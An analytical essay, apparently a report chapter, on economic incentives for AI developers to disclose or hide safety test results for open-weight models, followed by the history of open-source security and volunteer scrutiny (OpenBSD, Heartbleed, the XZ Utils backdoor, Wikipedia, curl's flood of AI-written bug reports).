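Better measurement should make firms disclose more. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, recounts another of Verrecchia's results, that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does the firm more damage. This suggests that vague AI safety tests leave firms less open about their findings as well as less informed.

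Smith points out that disclosure raises the price for some firms and lowers it for others but leaves the average unchanged, so firms that pay to disclose lose on average and would prefer to commit in advance never to do it. Before they knew how their own tests would turn out, developers could therefore all favour a custom of publishing nothing. Society might still lose, because the reports would have helped people who don't pay the developers.

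### Doubt about what the developer knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. As Smith explains Dye's answer, outsiders may doubt whether the manager knows anything. An uninformed manager cannot prove that he is uninformed, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

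These numbers illustrate Dye's argument and are not estimates for any real company. An AI model's safety is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and customers value the model at the safety they expect it to have. The developer has tested the model and knows its safety with probability p. Publishing the result is free, and customers reason correctly.

1. An informed developer publishes if its result is better than what customers assume about a silent developer. Let t be the cut-off. Because safety is evenly spread, t is also the share of informed developers that stay silent.
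2. Among all developers, a share 1 − p know nothing, and their models average 0.5. Another share, p × t, know the result and hide it, and their models average t/2.
3. Customers therefore value a silent developer's model at V = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t].
4. At the cut-off, silence and publication are equally good, so t = V. Solving this gives t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

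If p = 0.5, then t = 0.41, and 41% of informed developers stay silent. If p = 0.9, the share falls to 24%.

More testing thus makes each informed developer more likely to publish, but it also increases the number of informed developers, so the share of all developers that hide a result hardly changes, from 21% at p = 0.5 to 22% at p = 0.9. Customers can infer more from silence, however. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of developers that say nothing falls from 71% to 32%, and the share of those silent developers that are hiding something rises from 29% to 68%.

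A test that sometimes fails to give an answer also makes it possible to hide a bad result. In the example in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller announces a test result that shows high quality but keeps quiet about one that shows low quality, letting buyers suppose that the test was inconclusive. Tests of AI models often make this possible because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

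### Adding outside inspectors

Suppose outsiders examine the released weights and discover how safe the model really is with probability d = 0.2, whether or not the developer has tested it. If they expose a test result that the developer hid, the developer also suffers a penalty of 0.4 through fines, lawsuits or lost trust.

A developer at the cut-off that stays silent gets t − 0.4 if outsiders expose it and V if they do not. It is indifferent when

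t = 0.2 × (t − 0.4) + 0.8 × V,

which simplifies to t = V − 0.1. The formula for V stays the same, because the outsiders are equally likely to examine the models of developers that know nothing and of those that are hiding something. With p = 0.5, the equation becomes t² + 2.2t − 0.8 = 0, so t = 0.32. Silence among informed developers falls from 41% to 32%.

Repeating the calculation for other values of d shows what happens as scrutiny weakens:

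| Chance that outsiders expose the truth | Informed developers that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 40% | 17% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 0% | 41% |

Developers gain more from hiding flaws when fewer outsiders look for them. If a large funder withdrew, the public would not learn of the flaws its inspectors would have found, or of some results that developers would have published only because they feared exposure. Less disclosure could then reduce inspection further if inspectors rely on developers' reports to decide where to look. But more hidden flaws would also leave more for inspectors to find, which may draw some back. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

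In this example, only the penalty deters developers from staying silent. Without it, the share of silent developers stays at 41% at every value of d in the table. A developer at the cut-off then loses nothing by being found out, because exposure leaves it with the same reputation as publication would have. Outsiders would still inform customers about a fifth of the models.

The effect of an exposure also depends on what it reveals. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022), in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, added leaks to Dye's model and assumed that only a manager who has information can suffer one. The risk of a leak that reveals the whole truth makes managers disclose less. If nothing has leaked, investors think it more likely that there was nothing to leak, so they pay more for a silent firm. The risk of a leak that reveals only that the manager is hiding something makes managers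 disclose more, because investors then assume the worst. In one example, managers have information 80% of the time and 90% of leaks reveal everything. The share of informed managers who stay silent rises from 31% when there are no leaks to a peak of 36% when the chance of a leak is 72%.

In the worked example, if a 20% chance of exposure came from leaks inside the company and there were no penalty, silence would rise from 41% to 43%. Inspecting released weights doesn't have this side effect, because outsiders can examine a model even if its developer never tested it. For the same reason, inspection can show that a flaw exists but not that the developer concealed it. To prove that the developer knew, outsiders need emails, a former employee or a court order. If they could prove this in half the cases they exposed, silence would be 37% instead of 32%.

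The form of the penalty could also change the result. Ebert and colleagues report that Dye, in a 2017 study, found that a higher chance of discovery can make disclosure less likely when a seller must pay damages to buyers who discover that he withheld information. The 0.4 in the worked example is more like a fine than compensation. None of it goes to customers, so it cannot make them value a silent developer more highly.

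### Choosing not to know

So far p has been fixed, but a developer can decide whether to test. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to test so that there is no bad result to disclose. Whether this benefits the developer depends on how much a bad result would harm it.

In the simplest version of the example, with no outsiders and p = 0.5, a test is worth 0.17 to the developer on average. The developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so it has no reason to skip the test unless the test is expensive. Outsiders who expose the truth 20% of the time reduce the test's value to 0.14, since they sometimes tell customers, at no cost to the developer, what it would have published. Adding a penalty of 0.4 for concealment reduces the value to 0.11. A developer whose test costs 0.12 would therefore run it without the penalty but not with it.

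A law that required developers to publish every test result, but not to run any tests, would go further. Customers would know that a developer that published nothing had not tested, and would value its model at 0.5. A developer that tested would also get 0.5 on average, because it could no longer hide bad results. If testing cost anything, developers would then choose not to test, so a duty to publish works better alongside a duty to test.

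These calculations leave out a developer's best reason to test, which is the chance to fix a flaw before release. Delaney and colleagues similarly expect companies to do more safety research where it makes their products more useful. So strategic ignorance is least likely for flaws that annoy paying customers. It is more likely for dangerous capabilities that customers never encounter, and for flaws that the developer doesn't know how to remove.

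### A downstream developer with a private fix

Suppose a downstream developer finds a flaw in the released weights and repairs its own copy. Its competitors use the same weights and probably have the same flaw. If the developer says nothing, its product is better than theirs until they learn of the flaw.

*Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) examines a similar choice. Firms and other users often improve a product and then give the improvement away, even to competitors. This practice, called free revealing, can benefit the innovator because the product's manufacturer may adopt the improvement, refine it and maintain it. The innovator then gets a better version, but so do its competitors. With open-weight models, the manufacturer is the original developer, which could include a proper correction in its next release.

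For example, suppose a private fix is worth $1 million to the firm. The original developer could produce a fix worth $2 million, but switching to it would cost the firm $250,000. The flaw affects a competitor just as badly, so the competitor would also gain $2 million from the developer's fix. Let α be the share of the competitor's gain that the firm loses in sales. The firm gets $1 million by keeping quiet and $2 million − α × $2 million − $250,000 by revealing the flaw, so revealing pays if α is below 0.375. Revealing brings $1.35 million at α = 0.2 and $550,000 at α = 0.6.

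Harhoff and colleagues also vary how useful the innovation is to others. If the competitor would get only half as much from the fix, the firm would do better to reveal it at any α below 0.75. Shared weights make revealing less attractive in this respect, because a flaw in the weights may affect everyone who uses them. But they also make it more likely that a competitor has already found the same flaw. If one has, secrecy gives the firm no lead, and with the original numbers the limit on α rises from 0.375 to 0.75.

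None of this helps if the original developer ignores the report. The firm would give its competitors a fix and get no improved version in return, so on these terms it would have no reason to reveal the finding. A developer that doesn't reply to one report, as Mindgard says Moonshot didn't, may discourage other reports.

The cases that Harhoff and colleagues describe fit this pattern. A study of Australian libraries found that 26% of those with computerised catalogues had modified the software. The libraries shared their changes freely because they served different readers and had little to lose. IBM waited until it had a lead before sharing its method for making computer chips with copper connections instead of aluminium ones. It needed suppliers to build the equipment, and they would do so only if they could sell it to the whole industry. IBM therefore revealed more of the method over time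 but kept the most sensitive parts secret. Henkel later measured this practice, called selective revealing, among firms that adapt Linux for use inside devices. Hospitals and schools that use open-weight models may behave like the libraries, while start-ups selling similar products have more reason to behave like IBM.

Harhoff and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which found that details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. In the long run, then, firms often had to choose between revealing something now and having it leak later, which makes secrecy less attractive. This argument is weaker for open-weight models. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a fix that stays secret for a year is secret for the whole period in which competitors most need it.

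The calculation omits some benefits of revealing, such as a better reputation and favours in return. But Harhoff and colleagues were writing about innovations, and announcing one makes a firm look clever. A firm that announces a flaw tells its customers that they have been using a defective product, and it may alert attackers before it has repaired all its own copies. Free revealing is therefore probably less common for flaws than for improvements, even where the calculation gives the same result.

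### Rivals and vendors

A rival developer wants customers to think badly of the model it inspects, so its incentives are the reverse of the original developer's. If a rival took the developer's place in Dye's example, with the same 50% chance of knowing the truth, it would publish any result below 0.59 and keep quiet about better ones. That range includes everything the developer would hide. Well-funded rivals could therefore publish many of the findings that developers withhold, and no foundation or government would have to pay for it.

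But some findings would hurt the rival as well. Smith distinguishes between news that affects a single firm and news that affects a whole industry. A rival gains by publishing a flaw that comes from one developer's particular training, but publishing a flaw in a method that everyone uses gives customers a reason to test the rival's own models. A few large developers might also avoid scrutinizing one another's models for fear of retaliation. A company that sells only closed models has less to fear from a flaw that appears only when people can alter the weights, and it may gain if customers come to distrust open release altogether.

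A rival also gains by exaggerating, a possibility Grossman and Dye exclude by assuming that nobody lies. With released weights, others can repeat the rival's test and catch an invented result. A misleading selection of true results is harder to catch. The rival may remove the safeguards, try thousands of prompts and publish the worst answer, or compare its own service with safeguards to someone else's weights without them. Publishing the exact prompts, settings and number of attempts helps guard against this, and readers have good reason to discount a rival's report that omits them.

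A security vendor's incentive to publish depends on what it sells. If it sells protection, publishing a finding advertises its product, and a frightening finding attracts more buyers. A vendor that sells the findings themselves loses sales by publishing them. Suppose 20 clients would each pay $5,000 for a report that no one else can read. The vendor would lose $100,000 by publishing immediately, so it will do so only if the publicity is worth more than that. Once the clients have protected themselves, the report may be worth nothing to them, and then even a little publicity justifies publishing it. The vendor would therefore tend to delay publication, leaving people who cannot pay exposed in the meantime.

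*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if they sell services to the companies they assess. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a bad result, or to accept a clause that lets the developer decide whether to publish it. Customers cannot easily correct for this, because they rely on the evaluator's scores to judge qualities they cannot assess themselves. The paper mentions proposals for minimum standards on access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw from a case.

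### How well the theory fits open weights

Smith suggests using Dye's explanation when outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has information, and using the cost of disclosure as the explanation when the manager clearly has it. Both situations occur with open-weight models, sometimes for the same developer. Customers can be fairly sure that a large company has tested whether its model gives instructions for making bombs, but they have much less idea whether it has looked for a backdoor. It is therefore better to let p vary with the kind of flaw.

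The assumption that safety is a single number fits badly, because a developer usually has many results and can publish only the flattering ones. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one furnace has the lowest lifetime cost. A careful buyer would ask which comparisons the salesman left out. A customer reading about an AI model has to ask the same question, but may not know enough about possible tests to notice what is missing. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye 1986) offers a theory of such selective disclosure by managers.

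Open weights are also usually free, so there is no price to fall when customers suspect that a silent developer is hiding a bad result. A good reputation still helps a developer sell its hosted service, attract investment and recruit staff. But if downloads depend mainly on capability, a developer loses little by staying silent about safety, and even one with a good result may not bother to publish it.

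Evidence also suggests that firms are more candid than these models predict. Smith says managers often disclose bad news and cites a 2020 study in which voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often firms forecast poor results. Managers may want a reputation for honesty or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out later. Some AI developers will have the same motives, so a figure such as 41% shows the direction of the incentives but does not estimate how many developers hide results.

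### What erosion would look like

The worked example suggests that if commercial secrecy were spreading, published results would become fewer and better, without a matching improvement on tests that outsiders ran themselves. If the chance of outside exposure fell from 20% to zero, the share of developers publishing a result would fall from 34% to 29%, and the average published result would rise from 0.66 to 0.71, even though the models would be no safer. A fall in the number of published findings would not be enough evidence by itself, because models might have become safer or inspectors might have lost their funding.

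An independent body could detect this only by running the same tests on every major release for several years, including models whose developers had published nothing. The tests would need to stay secret or change regularly so developers could not train for them. If models from silent developers did increasingly worse than the rest, that would suggest more concealment, but it could also mean that weak developers had stopped testing. Internal documents could separate these explanations by showing who had known about a flaw and when.

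For downstream developers, the useful measure is how long a firm waits, after fixing its own copy of a model, to tell the original developer or the public. For vendors, the useful measures are the share of findings that only clients can read, how long those findings stay private, and how many contracts let the developer block publication. Growing delays would be a warning even if everyone eventually published, because a report protects very few users if most have already moved to the next model.

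## The record of open-source software and Wikipedia

The signatories of Microsoft's open letter cite open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, in support of open weights. Programmers have shared code for more than forty years, and volunteers have written Wikipedia since 2001, so researchers can check how often outsiders examine shared work and how long they keep doing so. They have found that people find and fix flaws in open code, though often slowly, and that a program's popularity is a poor guide to how many people maintain it.

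### Linus's law

Eric Raymond, a programmer, ran a mail program called fetchmail partly to test whether the methods behind Linux would work elsewhere. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) defended the slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux. *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, a set of university notes on the essay, also gives his longer version of the law, in which somebody will soon understand almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody, if a project has enough testers and co-developers.

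The law is hard to test because of the word "enough". Whenever a flaw survives for years, a defender can answer that too few people were looking. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, gave this answer in 2015 about recent flaws in open-source programs. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). He may have been right, but users of a program need to know how many people will look, and the law doesn't predict that. *Is open source security a myth* quotes a critic, Levy, who accepted that the source code was available and asked, "But is anyone reading it?"

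Raymond's argument also fits crashes better than vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Users complain when a program crashes, but a vulnerability may never trouble anyone who uses the program normally, so having many ordinary users helps less with security. In 2015 Felivel Camilo and two colleagues compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to their abstract, listed in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications*, the two were only weakly associated, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities.

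### Old flaws in OpenBSD

If people find and remove vulnerabilities faster than programmers add them, new discoveries in a piece of software should become rarer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out from his data that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods. If it does, finding and patching holes might do little good.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered him with better data on a single system. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, reasoning that if even OpenBSD did not improve, other software presumably would not either. They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years from the project's security page and four public databases. For each one, they searched the project's archive of changes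 to find when the faulty code had appeared and when it was fixed.

"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?", a study of OpenBSD, counted 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87, or 62%, were already present in version 2.3. Old code contained most of the flaws because it made up most of the code. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the first. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true figure must be higher, because this one leaves out flaws that nobody had yet found.

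But the software did improve. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the dates and estimated that the expected discovery rate fell from about one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. They also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 40 still hidden.

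Vulnerability reports do not record how many people were looking, how skilled they were or how long they spent, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge. Part of the fall could therefore reflect waning interest, though a later study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. They concluded that both became more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

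*Is open source security a myth* suggests that the median of 2.6 years seems to refute Raymond. That figure counts against the idea that publishing code leads to quick discovery of flaws, because discovery was slow even with OpenBSD's unusually attentive team. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that scrutiny eventually finds them.

Discovery may have become faster since then. Pebblebed's *kernel bugs* (2026), an analysis on an investment firm's blog, found that none of the known bugs introduced in 2010 into the kernel, the core of Linux, came to light within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. It attributes the change to automated testing tools such as Syzkaller, which dates from 2015, and to a larger number of reviewers. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the count leaves out bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet. The analysis also relies on a label linking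 each fix to the change that caused the bug, and kernel developers adopted that label only around 2013. Of the bugs that developers fixed in 2024 and 2025, 6.5% were still more than ten years old.

### More people in the same file

In 2009 Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined whether files in the Linux kernel were safer when more people had worked on them. They used the change log for the kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial edition of Linux, to count how many developers had worked on each file, and then checked which files had known vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

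Meneely repeated the analysis with later reports in his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*. His data cover 16 months of changes by 557 developers to 10,454 files, 284 of which turned out to be vulnerable. Of the files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. But only about 60 files had that many developers, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the vulnerable ones. About an eighth of all files had four or more developers, and these included 53% of the vulnerable ones.

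One explanation is that developers who do not coordinate may break one another's assumptions. Another is that the vulnerable files had been changed more often, an average of 14.2 times compared with 4.0 for the others, and each change could introduce a mistake. People may also search important files harder and so find more of their flaws. The thesis cannot separate these explanations. It also counts only people who changed the code, whereas Linus's law includes people who only read or test it.

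A 2014 study by Meneely and several students tests the law more directly, because it counts reviewers. They analysed 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, in which developers check a proposed change before the project accepts it, and 667 vulnerabilities that these reviews had missed. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. These are also only correlations, and managers may send extra reviewers to the code that worries them most. Still, they suggest that reviewers' experience with vulnerabilities matters more than the number of reviewers.

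### Popular packages that few people look after

Linus's law would be more reassuring if the most important software got the most attention. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, tested whether it does in Debian, a version of Linux made up of a large collection of free software that volunteers assemble and maintain. They took the idea from research on Wikipedia, where the most-read articles are often not the best. In a market, high demand for a neglected product would raise its price and draw in producers, but volunteers choose their own tasks without prices to guide them.

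Champion and Hill scored 21,902 software packages in three steps:

1. For importance, they counted how many computers had each package installed, using reports from 201,484 machines whose owners had agreed to share this information.
2. For quality, they measured how quickly the people in charge of each package resolved bugs, allowing for how serious each bug was. They drew on the full history of 461,656 bugs.
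3. They divided the importance rank by the quality rank and took the natural logarithm. Both ranks run from 1 for the lowest to 21,902 for the highest, so a package scores zero if they match and more than zero if it is more important than it is well kept.

For example, a package that ranks 20,000th in importance and 2,000th in quality scores 2.3, the logarithm of 10. Many packages had only a few bugs, which made their quality hard to estimate, so Champion and Hill called a package underproduced only if its score was above zero with 95% probability. At least 4,327 packages, about a fifth of the total, met this standard. Many of the worst were parts of the graphical desktop, such as a program that manages a computer's power settings.

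To check the measure, they looked at how often somebody other than the official maintainer had to update a package, which people at Debian regard as a warning sign. Their model predicts an average of 0.05 such updates for a package with a score of zero and 0.5 for one of the most underproduced packages. They note that the two measures are not fully independent, because a slow maintainer and many users may be enough to attract outside help.

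Champion and Hill showed that thousands of packages can have many users and comparatively poor upkeep, in a project with more than 1,400 contributors in a single year. They did not show that these packages go on to suffer more serious failures. Their method compares packages only with one another, so if all of Debian were short of labour, it would identify the worst cases and miss the general shortage. Slow repairs may also mean that the bugs are difficult.

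### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts most secure connections on the web. Champion and Hill write that in early 2014 it had four core developers, all volunteers. The foundation that raised money for it had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations.

Heartbleed was a flaw in a feature for checking that a connection still works. One computer sends a short message, states how long it is and asks for it back. The programmer who wrote the feature forgot to make the server check the stated length. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64,000 characters long and receive the word along with whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

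Another member of the team reviewed the code and missed the mistake, and OpenSSL released it in March 2012. The mistake remained for two years in one of the most widely used pieces of open-source software in the world. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently. OpenSSL announced the mistake and released a correction on 7 April 2014. All the finders were specialists paid to look for such mistakes. That two teams found it at almost the same time suggests that any expert who examined the code closely could have found it, and that hardly anyone had looked closely in those two years.

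The Heartbleed fix was only a few lines of code, but some sites were slow to install it. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014) scanned the web repeatedly after the bug's announcement. Most large sites updated quickly, but among the million most popular sites, about 3% of those using encryption were still vulnerable nearly two months later.

Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which about a dozen technology companies pledged a total of $3.9 million over three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and helped other neglected projects. The companies had relied on OpenSSL for years without paying for it, and they acted only after free riding had harmed them publicly. Champion and Hill mention a study by James Walden, who found that OpenSSL had fewer reported bugs before Heartbleed than after it.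 The low number of reports had been a sign of neglect, so a short list of known flaws may reflect neglect rather than safety.

### XZ Utils

Heartbleed was an accident, but an attacker deliberately put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. The attacker got it in by exploiting a shortage of volunteers.

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils alone for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer with the power to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have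 let the attacker run commands through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a computer remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor about five weeks later. He was measuring the speed of something else when he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced his finding on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other systems, but few of the stable versions that most people run.

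People on both sides of the argument about openness cite this case. Freund could trace the problem to its source within days because he had the code, and engineers around the world analyzed the attack over the following week. But nobody found the backdoor by reading the code. The attacker had hidden the harmful program in compressed files that looked like test data, and had put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where people normally read the code. Freund found the backdoor because he was unusually curious about a slow login. If the attacker had written faster code, the backdoor might have reached millions of servers.

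The financial response was less direct than after Heartbleed. In November 2024 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, announced a fund of $1.25 million to support security work at 125 projects, or about $10,000 each. That could pay for a short audit or some training, but not a second maintainer.

### How volunteer projects age

OpenSSL and XZ Utils seem to have had too few people working on them from the start. Wikipedia had plenty of editors but lost many of them. The English edition's active editors peaked at more than 50,000 in 2007 and had fallen to about 31,000 by 2013, while readership kept growing.

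Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, studied newcomers to find the cause of Wikipedia's decline. They read samples of new editors' first contributions and judged which had been made in good faith. The share of good-faith newcomers had not fallen much since 2006, but established editors were rejecting more of their work, and newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. Wikipedia had grown so fast that vandalism threatened to overwhelm it, and editors had responded with automated tools that could undo a bad edit in seconds. The tools worked against vandals, but they also drove away beginners who had made honest mistakes. Wikipedia's rules had also become harder for newcomers to change.

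TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) found a similar pattern across hundreds of smaller wikis, where they repeated as much of the Wikipedia analysis as they could.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, followed 683 wikis on the hosting site Wikia to test the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 argument that even democratic organisations end up under the control of a small group. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. The existing administrators did more of the editing on policy pages and undid more of the work of experienced contributors who were not administrators. These are signs that power became more concentrated, but they don't establish whether a given wiki was worse for it. A large project may need some control by experienced people to stay usable.

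A community that inspects AI models would struggle to keep both its recruits and its quality, because strict checks on contributions drive beginners away and loose checks let poor work through. XZ Utils shows that even a helpful newcomer can be dangerous, since the project's most helpful one in years was the attacker. Well-meaning newcomers also bring some risk. In a 2013 study of the Apache web server, Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities to the 124 changes that had introduced them, and found that a change was twice as likely to have introduced one when its author was new to that piece of code.

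### Companies that share some code, and companies that stop

Firms now pay developers to write much of today's open-source software. A firm can profit from revealing its work for free, but it also has reasons to reveal only part of what it knows. For *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes*, Henkel (2006) surveyed 268 developers who worked with embedded Linux, the versions of Linux that run inside devices such as routers and industrial machines. On average, their firms had made public about half of the Linux code they had written.

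This happened even though the Linux licence requires a firm that sells a device to give its customers the source code. The firm need not publish the code to everyone or release it before the device goes on sale, and it can keep some functions in separate programs that the licence does not cover. Firms protected the parts that set their products apart and shared more general code. Small firms shared more than large ones, mainly because they needed help from outside developers. The practice was stable without appeals to generosity because firms got improvements and maintenance in return for code that was worth little to them as a secret.

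If AI companies behaved the same way, they would share tools, general methods and perhaps flaws they all have, and keep quiet about whatever distinguishes their products. But Henkel studied useful code and had no data on how firms treat embarrassing discoveries.

Some companies have gone further and stopped releasing certain programs as open source. Between 2018 and 2024, MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each put new versions of a popular program under a more restrictive licence, in most cases to stop cloud providers or other competitors from selling it as a service without contributing much to its development. The earlier versions stayed open.

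*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) examined three programs that outsiders forked (copied and continued under a new name) after such a change. The companies' own employees had written most of Elasticsearch and Terraform, so those projects lost few outside contributors because of the new licences. Redis had depended more on outsiders, and many of them left for its fork, Valkey, which Amazon and Google support. The forks drew contributors from a wider range of organisations than the originals did, especially when a neutral foundation ran the fork. In 2024, Rachel Stephens of the research firm RedMonk compared several companies' finances before and after relicensing and found no clear sign that the change had made them grow faster. Elastic and Redis have since added an open-source licence again.

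Commercial pressure has led even some companies that built their business on open-source software to move it to more restrictive licenses. Others can limit the damage by continuing development from the last open version.

### curl and the flood of reports

Until recently, the usual worry about open-source security was that too few people were checking the code. Since 2025, AI tools that read code have made this checking easy, and the curl project's experience shows what happens next. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs inside cars, phones and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it for almost thirty years. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he repeats the project's usual estimate of perhaps thirty billion installations.

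For seven years curl ran a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of vulnerabilities. AISLE, a security company, says the project paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries, or about $1,100 each, which seems cheap for software so widely used. During 2025, however, people began to submit large numbers of chatbot-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and someone on curl's small security team had to read each one.

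LWN, a news site about Linux, describes Stenberg's attempts to stop them. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 he announced the end of the bounty, which was meant to recruit inspectors but had ended up attracting reports that wasted their time. He reasoned that people would keep sending junk as long as there was a chance of money.

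AI tools were already finding real flaws by then. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog's collection of reports on the subject. AISLE claims 29 valid findings from its tool, five of which are listed in the public vulnerability catalogue. AISLE sells the tool, so it has an incentive to publicise that number, but anyone can check the five entries.

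The junk reports then stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that reports became both more numerous and better in March, when the project returned to HackerOne, a site for receiving such reports. Ending the bounty may have helped, but the tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to know how much. Even among these better reports, 15–16% turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's machine-written summary of the post, and the rest are wrong or concern ordinary bugs.

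Better reports meant more work. In a late-May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said that long, detailed reports were arriving more than once a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was working more than ever before, and his wife had told him she was worried about his hours. At one report a day, if 15–16% describe real vulnerabilities, somebody has to confirm, fix, test and announce more than 50 vulnerabilities a year.

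Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that curl had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had just spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and had listed 22 issues, one of which the curl team had so far confirmed as a vulnerability. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, now lists 22 vulnerabilities that the project will fix in a release on 14 October. He brought the date forward by a few weeks because one of them was "rather significant".

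It is less clear whether all this has made users much safer. Willison reports that Stenberg wrote in May that every vulnerability of the last few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last serious one dated from October 2023. This suggests that most of the new work goes into minor flaws in an already solid program, but the October release shows that significant ones still turn up. Attackers can also use the same tools. *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se, notes that different people may report the same flaw several days running. If several people can find a flaw within days, an attacker may already be using it, and the maintainer has less time to prepare a fix quietly.

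AI companies now pay for part of the searching. Anthropic, for example, has offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. This may also help maintainers write corrections, but curl's shortage has shifted from people who look for flaws to people who can deal with them, and a model doesn't add people who know the code well enough to decide whether a correction is right. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* found that in the Linux kernel, the person who introduced a bug also fixed it in 29.7% of cases, which suggests how much repairs depend on the few people who already understand a piece of code.

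### What carries over to weights

Much of this record is about how people behave, and there is little reason to think they will behave differently around AI models. Users will assume somebody else has checked a popular model, as they did with OpenSSL. Experienced inspectors will be more useful than many casual ones. AI tools can write prompts and reports about a model even more easily than about a program, so a developer that invites reports should expect the same problem as curl. It may cope better than curl because a company can hire staff to read the reports, but it may also decide that the expense is not justified.

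Most of the technical differences make weights harder to inspect than source code. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, so once Mehta had found Heartbleed, he could point to the missing check and any competent reader could see that he was right. A model's weights are produced by training, and nobody can read them in this way. The closest parallel in software is the malicious code in XZ Utils, which the attacker hid in files that people could download but not read. Freund found it through its behaviour, which is also where people inspecting models usually have to start, but he could then trace that behaviour to its cause. Researchers who examine a model's internals can sometimes do part of this, with far more effort and less certainty.

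The faults of models are also statistical. A server with Heartbleed leaked memory every time someone sent it the right message, and a corrected server never did so again. A model may give a harmful answer to a certain kind of request once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
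|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

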